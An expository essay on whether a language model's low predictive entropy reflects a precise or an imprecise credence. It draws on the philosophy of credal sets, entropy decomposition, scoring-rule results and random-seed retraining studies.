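# Low predictive entropy and precise credence in large models

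## Background: output probabilities, degrees of belief and sets of probabilities

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The scores have no fixed scale. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities: if token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

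*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose only "yes" and "no" are possible, with scores of 4.6 and 0. Since exp(4.6) is about 99.5 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "yes" is 99.5/100.5, or about 0.99. The list of probabilities is the *predictive distribution* for that input. An image classifier works the same way, with categories in place of tokens.

That 0.99 looks very much like an exact degree of belief. Whether it is one depends on several distinctions that people don't usually make when they talk about "confidence".

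*Predictive entropy* is a number for how spread out a predictive distribution is. In bits, it is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

with the sum running over the possible answers. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit. A 99/1 split has 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Entropy nears zero when one answer takes almost all the probability.

A network can have low predictive entropy and still be wrong. It is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. Calibration is a property of a long run of answers, so even perfect calibration does not establish what underlies the probability of any single answer.

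### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing predicted, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. For a language model, the extra data can also be supplied in the prompt, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists worked examples in the prompt as one remedy for epistemic uncertainty.

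The border between the two is not fixed. Two classes may overlap when a learner records one feature of each case but separate cleanly when it records another, which shows that the apparent chance was ignorance. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that sorting every uncertainty into one of two categories creates conflicts. The rough distinction is still good enough to show what ordinary training leaves out.

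Training usually ends with one *checkpoint*, a single saved set of network weights, and the predictive distribution comes from those weights alone. Other weights might have fitted the training data about as well but given a different answer to the same question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, writing about classifiers, conclude that a standard network yields probabilities but "no information about the confidence in these probabilities". A language model can also express uncertainty in words, so their conclusion applies more clearly to its output probabilities than to everything it produces.

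One remedy is an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately for the same task and used together. Its prediction is usually a *model average*, the weighted mean of the networks' predictive distributions. Suppose one network gives "yes" 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. With equal weights the average is 0.5, which has 1 bit of entropy. Two networks that both give 0.5 have the same average, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two pairs. Subtracting the members' mean entropy from the entropy of the average does distinguish them, and the difference serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is 0.92 bits for the first pair and zero for the second.

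### Precise and imprecise credence

Philosophers call an agent's degree of belief in a proposition a *credence*. On the classical Bayesian view, a single probability function assigns exactly one number to every proposition the agent can entertain. A credence given by a single number is called *precise*, or *sharp*.

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that people have precise credences outside of casinos. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, a handbook chapter written years before the date in question, Mahtani considers the claim that it will snow in London on New Year's Day 2026. No particular probability comes to mind, but a range such as 0.1 to 0.4 might fit better. For snow on Midsummer's Day, the range might be 0.01 to 0.05. A credence is *imprecise* when it is a range of numbers rather than a single number. A set of probability functions, called a *credal set*, then represents the agent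 in place of a single function. The *lower* and *upper probability* of a proposition are the smallest and largest probabilities that any function in the set gives it.

Whatever holds in every probability function in a credal set holds of the agent. If every function makes snow more likely at New Year than at midsummer, the agent considers snow more likely at New Year. If the functions give different probabilities for snow at New Year, the agent's exact credence in it is indeterminate. The set also contains information that the ranges of probabilities leave out. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that an agent's credence may range from 0 to 1 in heads and from 0 to 1 in tails, while every function in the set still makes the two add up to 1.

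Four cases show that entropy and precision are separate matters.

| Case | Credence | Entropy | Kind of credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, on a coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 1 bit | Precise |
| Heads, on an unfamiliar coin | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.72 to 1 bit | Imprecise |
| A well-attested fact | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | Precise |
| A likely claim on thin evidence | 0.90 to 0.999 | 0.01 to 0.47 bits | Imprecise |

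The well-attested fact could be a date of birth copied from a register in which one entry in a hundred is known to be wrong. The likely claim might be that a small firm, about which almost nothing is known, will still be trading next month. Every function in the set makes that claim probable and has low entropy, but the chance of being wrong ranges from one in ten to one in a thousand, a hundredfold difference that would matter a great deal to an insurer. The claim's probability therefore ranges from 0.9 to 0.999, which includes 0.99, so a network that outputs 0.99 could be in either position.

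Some of an agent's apparent imprecision may come from the measurement. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a probability from a model, such as reading token probabilities, sampling answers, asking for a number or offering bets. The encyclopedia distinguishes belief from its elicitation. Elicitation can make an exact credence look imprecise if the agent's answers are scattered, and it can make an agent without an exact credence appear to have one if the format requires a number.

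### Outcomes, weighted models and bare sets

"Uncertainty" can mean a spread of probability over outcomes, a second-order distribution over probabilities, or an unweighted set of probabilities, and only the last of these is imprecise credence.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is over outcomes, such as heads and tails. A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over which first-order probability is correct. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, gives the example of a coin minted in an unscrupulous gambler's basement. There is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that its probability of landing heads is 0.6, and a 10% chance that this probability is 0.4.

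This looks like a richer and more hesitant state of mind than a plain 0.5. For the next toss, though, it reduces to a plain 0.5. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, states the principle: the probability of an outcome must equal its expected value under the second-order distribution. Write PP(*P*ᵢ) for the probability that *P*ᵢ is the correct function. Then

*P*(*w*) = Σᵢ PP(*P*ᵢ) × *P*ᵢ(*w*),

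which for the gambler's coin is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5. An agent whose credence departed from this mean would be open to exploitation by a cunning bettor. Kyburg's conclusion is that the two levels are really one, a single joint distribution over models and outcomes, and that nothing conceptual is gained by keeping them apart.

A Bayesian who is very unsure which model is right still has one precise credence. Pearl adds that no single bet could distinguish her from someone who thinks the coin is fair. Her doubt about the model does affect how she learns. Her credence in heads starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.504 after one toss lands heads. If she had begun by treating every possible bias as equally likely, it would also have started at 0.5 but risen to 2/3. If she knew the coin was fair, it would stay at 0.5.

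A credal set has no weights with which to average its probability functions. Suppose two models of the small firm give the same proposition probabilities of 0.90 and 0.999. A Bayesian who finds the models equally plausible has a credence of 0.9495. An agent whose credal set contains both functions, and who has no view on their relative plausibility, has a lower probability of 0.90, an upper probability of 0.999 and no single credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent that makes its decisions with the weighted mean does not have a genuinely imprecise credence, whatever mechanism produces that credence.

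The difference matters for ensembles, because averaging models requires someone to choose weights, even if the weights are equal. Averaging can also introduce features that no member has. Suppose one function gives each of two propositions a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the propositions as independent. Their even average gives each proposition 1/2 but puts the probability that both are true at 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence requires. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), which brings credal sets to language models, describes the imprecise approach as keeping a set of plausible distributions "rather than a selected mixture". Lassiter's *Representing credal imprecision* sets out the rival approach, which represents the same uncertainty with hierarchical Bayesian models and in effect restores the weights.

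### Why thin evidence might call for imprecise credence

The main argument for leaving the weights out concerns evidence. Suppose you have watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and have never seen a second coin tossed. The evidence is equally *balanced* for both coins, since it favours neither side, but it has far more *weight* for the first. A credence of 0.5 for each coin reflects the balance but not the weight. The philosopher James Joyce holds that a degree of belief should be no sharper than the evidence requires, and that the untested coin therefore calls for a range, because nothing supports any exact number.

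With coins, symmetry is a reason to choose 0.5. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga describes a case with no such reason to choose any particular number. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste from a bag, and you have to decide how confident to be that toothpaste comes next. Elga nevertheless rejects imprecise credence.

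Mahtani reports that some supporters of imprecision think rationality requires an imprecise credence in such cases, while others think it only permits one. Even Joyce allows exceptions. For example, he permits a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads if the coin's chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 but the coin comes from a bag in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. Not knowing the chance is evidently not enough to require an imprecise credence; one must also lack grounds for weighing the possibilities against each other.

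Defenders of precision reasonably reply that a single probability function does record the weight of evidence, in how much its credences would change with new evidence. One more head barely changes the credence for a coin already tossed a hundred times, but a first head changes it a lot for an untested coin. The figures for the gambler's coin confirm this. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reply cannot justify a preference for betting on the tested coin when the stakes are equal. Ranges also have problems. Elga argues that they allow an agent to refuse a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. In addition, a range that starts at 0 to 1 never narrows under the standard rule for updating, whatever the evidence.

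Most of this dispute is about what a rational agent ought to do. A trained network need not be rational, so it could behave like either kind of agent, whichever side is right.

### The effectively sharp believer

Testing whether a network has precise credences requires a standard that evidence could show it meets or fails. An *effectively sharp believer* is an agent whose answers, revisions and choices all follow, within a stated tolerance, from one probability function. The idea has a precedent in the encyclopedia's remark that people's credences are often precise enough for them to act more or less like strict Bayesians, much as Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for most purposes.

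The same function must predict the agent's stated probabilities, its choices and how it revises its credences. Suppose a network states 0.99 when asked but accepts and refuses bets as though the figure were 0.80. It fails this requirement at a tolerance of 0.05, because no single number is that close to both, even if its answers and its bets are each internally consistent. After learning *E*, the agent's credence in *X* should be close to *p*(*X* and *E*)/*p*(*E*), where *p* is the function that predicted its earlier answers. An output of 0.99 is one answer under one method of elicitation, and it doesn't show how the network would revise its credences or choose.

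The choice of tolerance needs care, particularly near certainty. The range from 0.90 to 0.999 counts as sharp at a tolerance of 0.05, because 0.95 is within 0.05 of every number in it, but not at a tolerance of 0.01. In odds, the same range runs from 9 to 1 up to 999 to 1, so an experimenter who sets the tolerance in odds would find the same agent very imprecise.

The definition does not refer to what goes on inside the agent. This suits a functionalist view of credence, on which a degree of belief is whatever plays the right part in decisions, assertions and reasoning. Someone who thinks credence is a real quantity in the head will want evidence beyond behaviour, which for a neural network would mean looking at its internal states.

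## Mathematical arguments: what one output distribution leaves undetermined

A network's output of 0.99 for "yes" doesn't show whether other networks trained on the same data would agree or whether half of them would give "no" 0.99. Decomposing the entropy of the networks' average prediction separates out this disagreement.

### Splitting the entropy of an average

Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of model *i*, with the weights adding up to 1, and let *p*ᵢ be its predictive distribution. The model average is *q* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ. Substituting this for the first *q* in the entropy formula, and writing Σ without an index for a sum over the possible answers, gives

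*H*(*q*) = −Σ *q* log₂ *q* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *q*).

The bracket is the surprise, in bits, that someone who predicts with the average should expect if model *i* is right. Someone who predicted with model *i* itself would expect only *H*(*p*ᵢ). The excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

*D*(*p*ᵢ‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*q*),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So

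*H*(*q*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *H*(*p*ᵢ) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *D*(*p*ᵢ‖*q*).

The first term is the members' expected entropy. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) shows that the second is the *mutual information* between the answer and the model, which is the average number of bits by which learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the same identity for a continuous spread of models and label the two terms aleatoric and epistemic.

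For the equally weighted pair of networks at 0.99 and 0.01, the expected entropy is 0.08 bits, while the entropy of their average prediction, 0.5, is 1 bit. The first network's divergence from that average is 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5), or about 0.92 bits, and the second's is the same by symmetry. So nearly all the uncertainty in the average comes from not knowing which network to trust.

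Removing one of the two networks leaves the other with a weight of 1. The average is then that network's own distribution, so the divergence is zero, whatever the network has learned and whatever the question. Lin and colleagues point out that a deployed language model is a single checkpoint, so the calculation counts all the remaining entropy as noise in the task, even where it reflects missing knowledge. They add that hidden states can carry information that the output distribution lacks, so the zero results from the calculation and may not describe the network.

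Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of an image classifier that assigned a probability of 87.63% to "stone wall" for a picture of something else. Applied to that one network, the split would attribute all the remaining uncertainty to chance in the picture.

Sampling more answers from the same checkpoint doesn't restore the missing term, because every sample comes from the same distribution. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a language model that gives the same wrong answer five times to a question on which it had little training. *Semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings, is zero here, as it is for a question the model knows well. According to the paper, entropy tracks uncertainty only if the training data match the real world and the model has fitted those data without bias. No one can check either condition from the output.

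### When low entropy does limit disagreement

By the same identity, low entropy does imply agreement among the members when the output is a true model average. The members' expected entropy cannot be negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average. If the average gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits.

The average also limits the total weight of models that strongly disagree with it. If the average probability of "yes" is 0.99, the average for "no" is 0.01. Any model that gives "no" at least 0.5 contributes at least half its weight to that 0.01, so such models can have a total weight of at most 0.02. Someone who has the right models and weights can conclude from a sharp average that serious disagreement is improbable.

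Low entropy in one member places no such limit on the mutual information. Suppose the network that gives "yes" probability 0.99 has negligible weight, and the remaining weight is split evenly between networks that give "yes" probability 1 and networks that give it probability 0. The mutual information is then close to 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, even though the first network's output distribution hasn't changed.

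*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) lists prediction with a single network among the situations in which researchers have found the entropy of the average distribution inadequate. The risk for the user is that the network's distribution differs from the true model's, and the user may never use the average. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* therefore argues for measuring divergence from the true model, which could be any of the candidates. If the network in use assigns an outcome a probability of 0.99 and the true model assigns it 0.01, that divergence is about 6.5 bits, whereas each diverges from their average by 0.92 bits.

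The conclusion therefore depends on whether the network's output can be used in place of the average. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) states the condition that the prediction from the single best-fitting set of weights must equal the mean prediction over all sets of weights that remain plausible given the data. This holds when retraining would hardly change the answer, but fails badly for the pair at 0.99 and 0.01, where the average is 0.5. Measured disagreement between networks trained from different random seeds is direct evidence on whether the condition holds.

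A single network might also meet the condition by doing the averaging itself. For a network trained on the toss records of thousands of different coins and then shown a few tosses of a new one, the best prediction is an average over the biases the new coin might have. If the network has learned to make that prediction, its output counts as a model average, and low entropy bounds the remaining disagreement about the coin's bias. The bound does not cover hypotheses that the network leaves out of its average.

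### What mutual information measures

Even where the bound applies, it is a bound on mutual information, which *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues measures divergence between models, not ignorance. Suppose two networks that have learned no Swahili both assign 0.5 to each answer to the *kichwa* question. Because they agree, the mutual information is zero and the split attributes the whole bit of entropy to chance, although a dictionary would settle the question. The mutual information would also be zero if both networks had learned the same mistake and assigned 0.99 to the wrong answer.

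The mutual information peaks at one bit, when two equally weighted models are certain of opposite outcomes. It is only about 0.28 bits when the weight is spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, which is the usual Bayesian way to represent knowing nothing about a coin.

Mutual information also varies for the same gap between two models' probabilities, depending on where those probabilities lie. Two models that assign 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that assign 0.8 and 1 have 0.11 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* avoids this by using variance in place of entropy. If the models' probabilities *p*ᵢ for a yes/no question average *q*, the total variance is *q*(1 − *q*). It is the sum of the mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and the variance of the *p*ᵢ, which is 0.01 for both pairs.

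Any measure of a large language model's epistemic uncertainty is undefined until someone has chosen the rival models and how much weight each should get. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls mutual information a fundamentally Bayesian object because it requires a probability distribution over the model's parameters. Lin and colleagues warn that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty changes with the class of models under consideration.

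### A confident average with one dissenter

Even if the models are the right ones and the average is a true average, low entropy is not enough for a precise credence.

Suppose 99 networks give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the average is 0.9802, and its entropy is 0.14 bits. The members' expected entropy is 0.08 bits, as before, so the mutual information is 0.06 bits. By any entropy standard, the group is confident and nearly unanimous, but the unweighted set of probabilities runs from 0.01 to 0.99.

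The difference affects what an agent would do. Under the average probability, a bet that wins $1 on "yes" and loses $20 on "no" is worth about 58 cents, so a Bayesian who accepts the weights should take it. Under the dissenter's probability, the same bet loses nearly $20 on average, so an agent who acts only when the expected value is positive under every function in the set will turn it down.

One dissenting network in a hundred may be a fluke, but dismissing it as one assigns weights to the networks. Equal weights for training runs reflect how often the procedure reaches a given answer, and a procedure could favour a wrong answer 99 times out of 100 because of some quirk that all the runs share. Reporting only the range of the networks' probabilities avoids weights, but one failed run is enough to stretch that range almost from 0 to 1, and adding networks can widen it but never narrow it.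 A sensible credal set needs some test for which functions belong in it, and the entropy of the average does not provide one.

### Two coins and the second toss

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show in *From Predictions to Decisions* that a distribution for one answer leaves out much of what even an ordinary Bayesian believes. They compare two agents predicting the tosses of a coin. One thinks each toss has a 2/3 probability of landing heads, independently of the others. The other thinks the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3.

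Both agents assign heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, so no score based on one toss can distinguish them. Their probabilities for several tosses are very different. The first agent's probability that all *n* tosses land tails is (1/3)ⁿ, or about 1 in 59,000 for ten tosses. The second agent's is 1/3, however many tosses there are.

In a low-entropy version, one agent gives heads a probability of 0.99 on each toss independently, and another is 99% sure that the coin has two heads and 1% sure that it has two tails. Both predictive distributions for the next toss have 0.08 bits of entropy. This entropy is all chance for the first agent but all mutual information for the second, because each hypothesis fixes the outcome. The second agent therefore reaches the bound from the previous argument exactly. If the first toss lands tails, the first agent still gives heads a probability of 0.99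 on the next toss, while the second gives it zero.

Wen and colleagues also describe a decision that depends on the difference. A service must recommend two films to a customer who is equally likely to be either of two types, and it succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one. In the first pair, one film is almost certain to please one type and displease the other, and the second film does the reverse. In the second, milder pair, each film pleases one type with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5, and the two films favor opposite types. Judged singly, each milder film is more likely to please the customer, at 0.62 against 0.5. But the customer has about a 13.5% chance of enjoying neither milder film, and is nearly certain to enjoy one of the first pair. The service needs a joint prediction to identify the better pair.

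They also prove a general guarantee. If a decision depends on a fixed group of outcomes and its reward lies between 0 and 1, then acting on an approximate joint prediction instead of the ideal Bayesian one lowers expected reward by at most √(2*d*), where *d* is the expected divergence of the approximation from the ideal, in nats. Predicting each outcome accurately on its own does not guarantee this.

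Machine learning typically scores predictions separately rather than jointly. Language models are a partial exception, because a passage's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a training text records ten tosses of one coin, the loss therefore depends on the joint prediction. This is why experiments on pair prediction show a model a first answer and then ask it for a second.

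Joint predictions could show whether a model's 0.99 reflects confidence that the chance is 0.99 or uncertainty between hypotheses that assign different chances. But both of Wen and colleagues' agents have precise credences. A joint distribution over a thousand tosses is still one probability function, and representing a set of probability functions would require more than one joint distribution.

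### Why training returns one distribution

Standard training gives a network no way to supply more than one output distribution. The usual loss, *log loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the answer that occurred. It is attractive because it is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster with a precise belief gets the best expected score only by reporting that belief. For someone who believes that rain has a probability of 0.6, a report of *r* has an expected loss of −0.6 log *r* − 0.4 log(1 − *r*), which is lowest at *r* = 0.6.

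In training, the frequencies in the data take the place of the forecaster's belief. Suppose a question occurs ten times in the data, nine times with the answer "yes". Considering those cases alone, the output with the lowest loss is a probability of 0.9 for "yes". It is also 0.9 if the question occurs 10,000 times with 9,000 answers of "yes", even though there is a thousand times as much evidence. If the question never occurs, the loss contains no term for it, and weights fitted to other questions determine the output.

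The softmax converts scores into probabilities but discards their overall level. Scores of 104.6 and 100 give "yes" a probability of 0.99, as do scores of 4.6 and 0, so any information the level might have carried about the amount of evidence is lost. A language model can write "between 60 and 90 percent", but it also draws each token of that phrase from a single distribution.

Strict properness implies that a forecaster with a precise belief expects the best score from reporting it honestly, but not that everyone who reports a number had a precise belief to begin with.

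### Scoring a set

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that, in the most direct version of the problem, no score can reward an honest report of a set. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well, in expectation, as any other report according to every function in the forecaster's set. They prove that such a score must be the same for all reports, so it does not reward honesty.

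With two outcomes, rain and no rain, a forecaster could report the probability of rain as "exactly 0.7" or "anywhere from 0 to 1". The expected score of each report is a straight line when plotted against the probability of rain. A forecaster whose set of probabilities is the whole range must never do worse by reporting that range, so the line for "anywhere from 0 to 1" is nowhere below the line for "exactly 0.7". A forecaster who believes exactly 0.7 must not do worse by reporting 0.7, so the lines meet at that point. If two straight lines meet strictly between 0 and 1 and one is never below the other, they are the same line. The two reports therefore always earn the same score, and the same argument applies to 0.2 or 0.95.

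Singh and colleagues cite similar impossibility results from 2012, 2015 and 2017, and report that some philosophers attribute the impossibility to imprecision itself, not to a defect in the scores. An imprecise forecaster is hard to incentivize because it often has no settled preference between two reports, when one looks better according to some functions in the set and the other according to the rest.

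They get around the theorem by including the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the forecaster's range for rain is 0.5 to 0.7, and the user announces that she will act on the midpoint and pay the forecaster a share of the proceeds. A report of exactly 0.6 leads to the same action and the same pay as the honest range, so honesty has no advantage. Now suppose she instead picks the weights for the two ends at random after receiving the report. A forecaster who misstates either end will sometimes cause an action that the forecaster considers worse. Singh and colleagues prove that honesty is then the unique best policy, provided that every weighting could come up and that each probability has its own best action.

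This does get around the theorem, but it requires the user to act, for each draw of the weights, as if she had a single precise belief from the set, and the forecaster to judge reports with weights the user supplied. The paper leaves applications to machine learning for future work. Ordinary log loss has no term that rewards a network for representing a set, so we should expect training to produce a single output distribution whether or not the evidence supports a single number.

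### Can doubt about the right probability be averaged away?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent always has these weights. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that an agent who lacks firm evidence can keep a precise credence while being unsure whether it is the right one.

Carr starts from the complaint that any exact number would be arbitrary in cases like Elga's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish. She replies that any exact range is arbitrary too, since there is no more reason to choose 0.2 to 0.8 than 0.2 to 0.80001. Defenders of ranges might say that several ranges are permissible, but defenders of precision can then say the same about numbers. Defenders of ranges might instead insist on the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown. But people hardly ever know the chances of anything, so under this rule they could hardly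 ever be more confident of one thing than of another.

The most natural fix is to make the edges of the range vague by giving some functions in the set more weight than others. Carr asks what the weights mean. Presumably they measure how well each function fits the evidence. But a rational agent already has credences about what the evidence supports, and the weights look just like those credences. The set is then redundant, because the agent simply has precise credences and is unsure whether they are rational.

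Carr does not claim that these doubts determine what an agent's credence should be. She mentions a principle that would make the credence the weighted mean of all the credences that might be rational, but she leaves open whether to accept it. She also declines to say which credence is right in the jellyfish case, because she thinks an agent in that position should withhold judgment on that question.

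Joyce's best-known objection to precision resembles the case of the two coins but concerns repeated events. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and treat every bias as equally likely. In 100 tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is then equally probable, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that your ignorance justifies preferring a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one. Carr answers that you may be unsure whether it does. This answer is consistent, but on the conservative view of action that she describes, you should still bet according to your credence in the outcome, whatever your doubts about that credence. Anyone who thinks those doubts should affect the choice will feel that the objection stands.

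DiGiovanni (2025) takes the opposite view in *Should you go with your best guess?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He defines a credence as the weight an agent gives to a possibility because of how plausible it seems, and distinguishes this from the odds at which the agent would bet. Someone with a gun to their head can always name a number. He argues that this may make the number better than any other number without making it better than the answer "indeterminate", which the gunman has ruled out.

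DiGiovanni argues that averaging doesn't help, because the considerations that left the probability unsettled usually leave the weights unsettled too. Even equal weights can give different answers depending on how one describes the problem. Suppose an event requires two independent steps, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The event's probability then lies between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. Taking the midpoint of each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. He concludes that averaging discards the fact that the agent had no good reason to choose one set of weights over another.

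He concedes Carr's point that the ends of a range are arbitrary, but replies that a range is a crude model of something vague and still requires less arbitrary choice than a single number. He avoids the step Carr's argument depends on, because he never adds weights to fix the arbitrary ends. This also leaves him without an account of where the ends are, and he says he doesn't know what the ideal model would be.

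A network with a softmax output has to produce a number for every input, like a person forced at gunpoint to name one, so on DiGiovanni's view the number may not be its credence. On Carr's view it may well be, but any doubt about it would have to appear in the network's answers to other questions, such as whether the evidence supports 0.99 or only 0.9.

The two sides also disagree about how slight evidence should change an agent's beliefs. DiGiovanni's example is whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Suppose an open letter in favour of a pause goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and that signatures are at least weak evidence that a pause would help. An agent with a precise credence of 0.5 should now think it more likely than not that a pause would help. An agent whose credence ranges from well below 0.5 to well above it should shift the whole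 range up a little and still have no view about whether a pause is more likely to help than not. A softmax output would rise slightly above 0.500 in either case, so a test for this difference has to look at comparisons and choices.

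## Training experiments: changing the random seed and adding reinforcement learning

A training run uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights and the order of the training text. These numbers are generated from a *seed*, an arbitrary number that the experimenter picks. The most direct way to find out whether a network's probability of 0.99 was due to luck is to retrain it with a new seed and change nothing else. If other seeds lead to different answers, the data and the training objective did not determine a single model, which machine-learning researchers call *underspecification*.

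### Ten runs of the same model

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of language models with public weights and training data. The new runs used nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten seeds per size. Every run trained on the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents in 143,000 steps, but each had its own initial weights and its own grouping of the documents into batches.

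The team gave the models multiple-choice tests and compared each run's answers with those of one reference run of the same size. Their measure, *Cohen's kappa*, corrects for lucky agreement. If two runs choose the same option on a share *a* of the questions, and chance alone would produce a share *c*, then

κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. On a test with four options and answers spread evenly over them, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option on 62.5% of the questions.

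Accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed. On the four tests where every model size beat guessing, only two of the fifty runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both runs trained 410-million-parameter models and had spikes in their training loss.

Scores can therefore stay stable across runs that disagree on many individual questions. But kappa doesn't measure how confident the disagreeing runs were. A model that gives its top two options 0.26 and 0.25 may switch between them after a tiny change in its weights, and models this small often did no better than guessing on the harder tests. Disagreement would be much more serious if two runs each gave 0.99 to opposite answers, and finding such pairs requires comparing the probabilities.

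### Divergence between the probabilities

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) makes that comparison for five of the ten seeds at each size. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*p*‖*p*′) between the next-token distributions *p* and *p*′ of two runs, then averages it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The average goes through four phases.

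| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Nearly constant | Close to uniform over the vocabulary |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Approach overall word frequencies, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to depend on context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models | Make better use of earlier text in the passage |

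Larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they began. The largest models here have only 410 million parameters. One of the five training runs at that size had a loss spike, which may make these models look less alike than they normally would.

The models' predictions of the text improved throughout training, even while the runs were moving apart. Both can happen at once if the runs learn different things. Suppose that two yes/no questions, A and B, both have the answer "yes", and that two networks start by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5 on each. Their predictions are identical, with an average loss of 1 bit. Later, one network gives "yes" 0.99 on A but still 0.5 on B, while the other does the reverse. Each network's average loss has fallen to 0.51 bits, but the average divergence between them has risen from zero to 1.6 bits. The two networks agreed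 most before learning either answer, and the real runs likewise became much more alike while their outputs were settling on overall word frequencies, before they had learned to use context.

The runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as determiners and prepositions, but on infrequent words they ended training further apart than they started. Names, dates and technical terms tend to be infrequent, so the runs probably agreed least on the words that answer factual questions.

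Fehlauer and colleagues also sorted tokens by *surprisal*, the trained model's log loss on the token that came next. Where surprisal was very low, models trained with different seeds had strongly converged. A prediction that is both confident and correct therefore seems to hold when the seed changes. Sorting by surprisal doesn't separate confident mistakes from cases where the model was merely unsure, because both have high surprisal.

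### Larger models and fine-tuning

There is less evidence above 410 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, and it still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their initial weights. Those runs would suit a question-by-question comparison, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints are not public. All of these models are small by current standards, so the claim that the largest models reconverge is an extrapolation.

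A very small difference is enough to make two training runs diverge. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two sources added up as independent noise, the standard deviation with both changed would be about 0.0105. These are rough estimates from five runs per condition, but they fit the idea that training amplifies almost any small difference to about the same extent.

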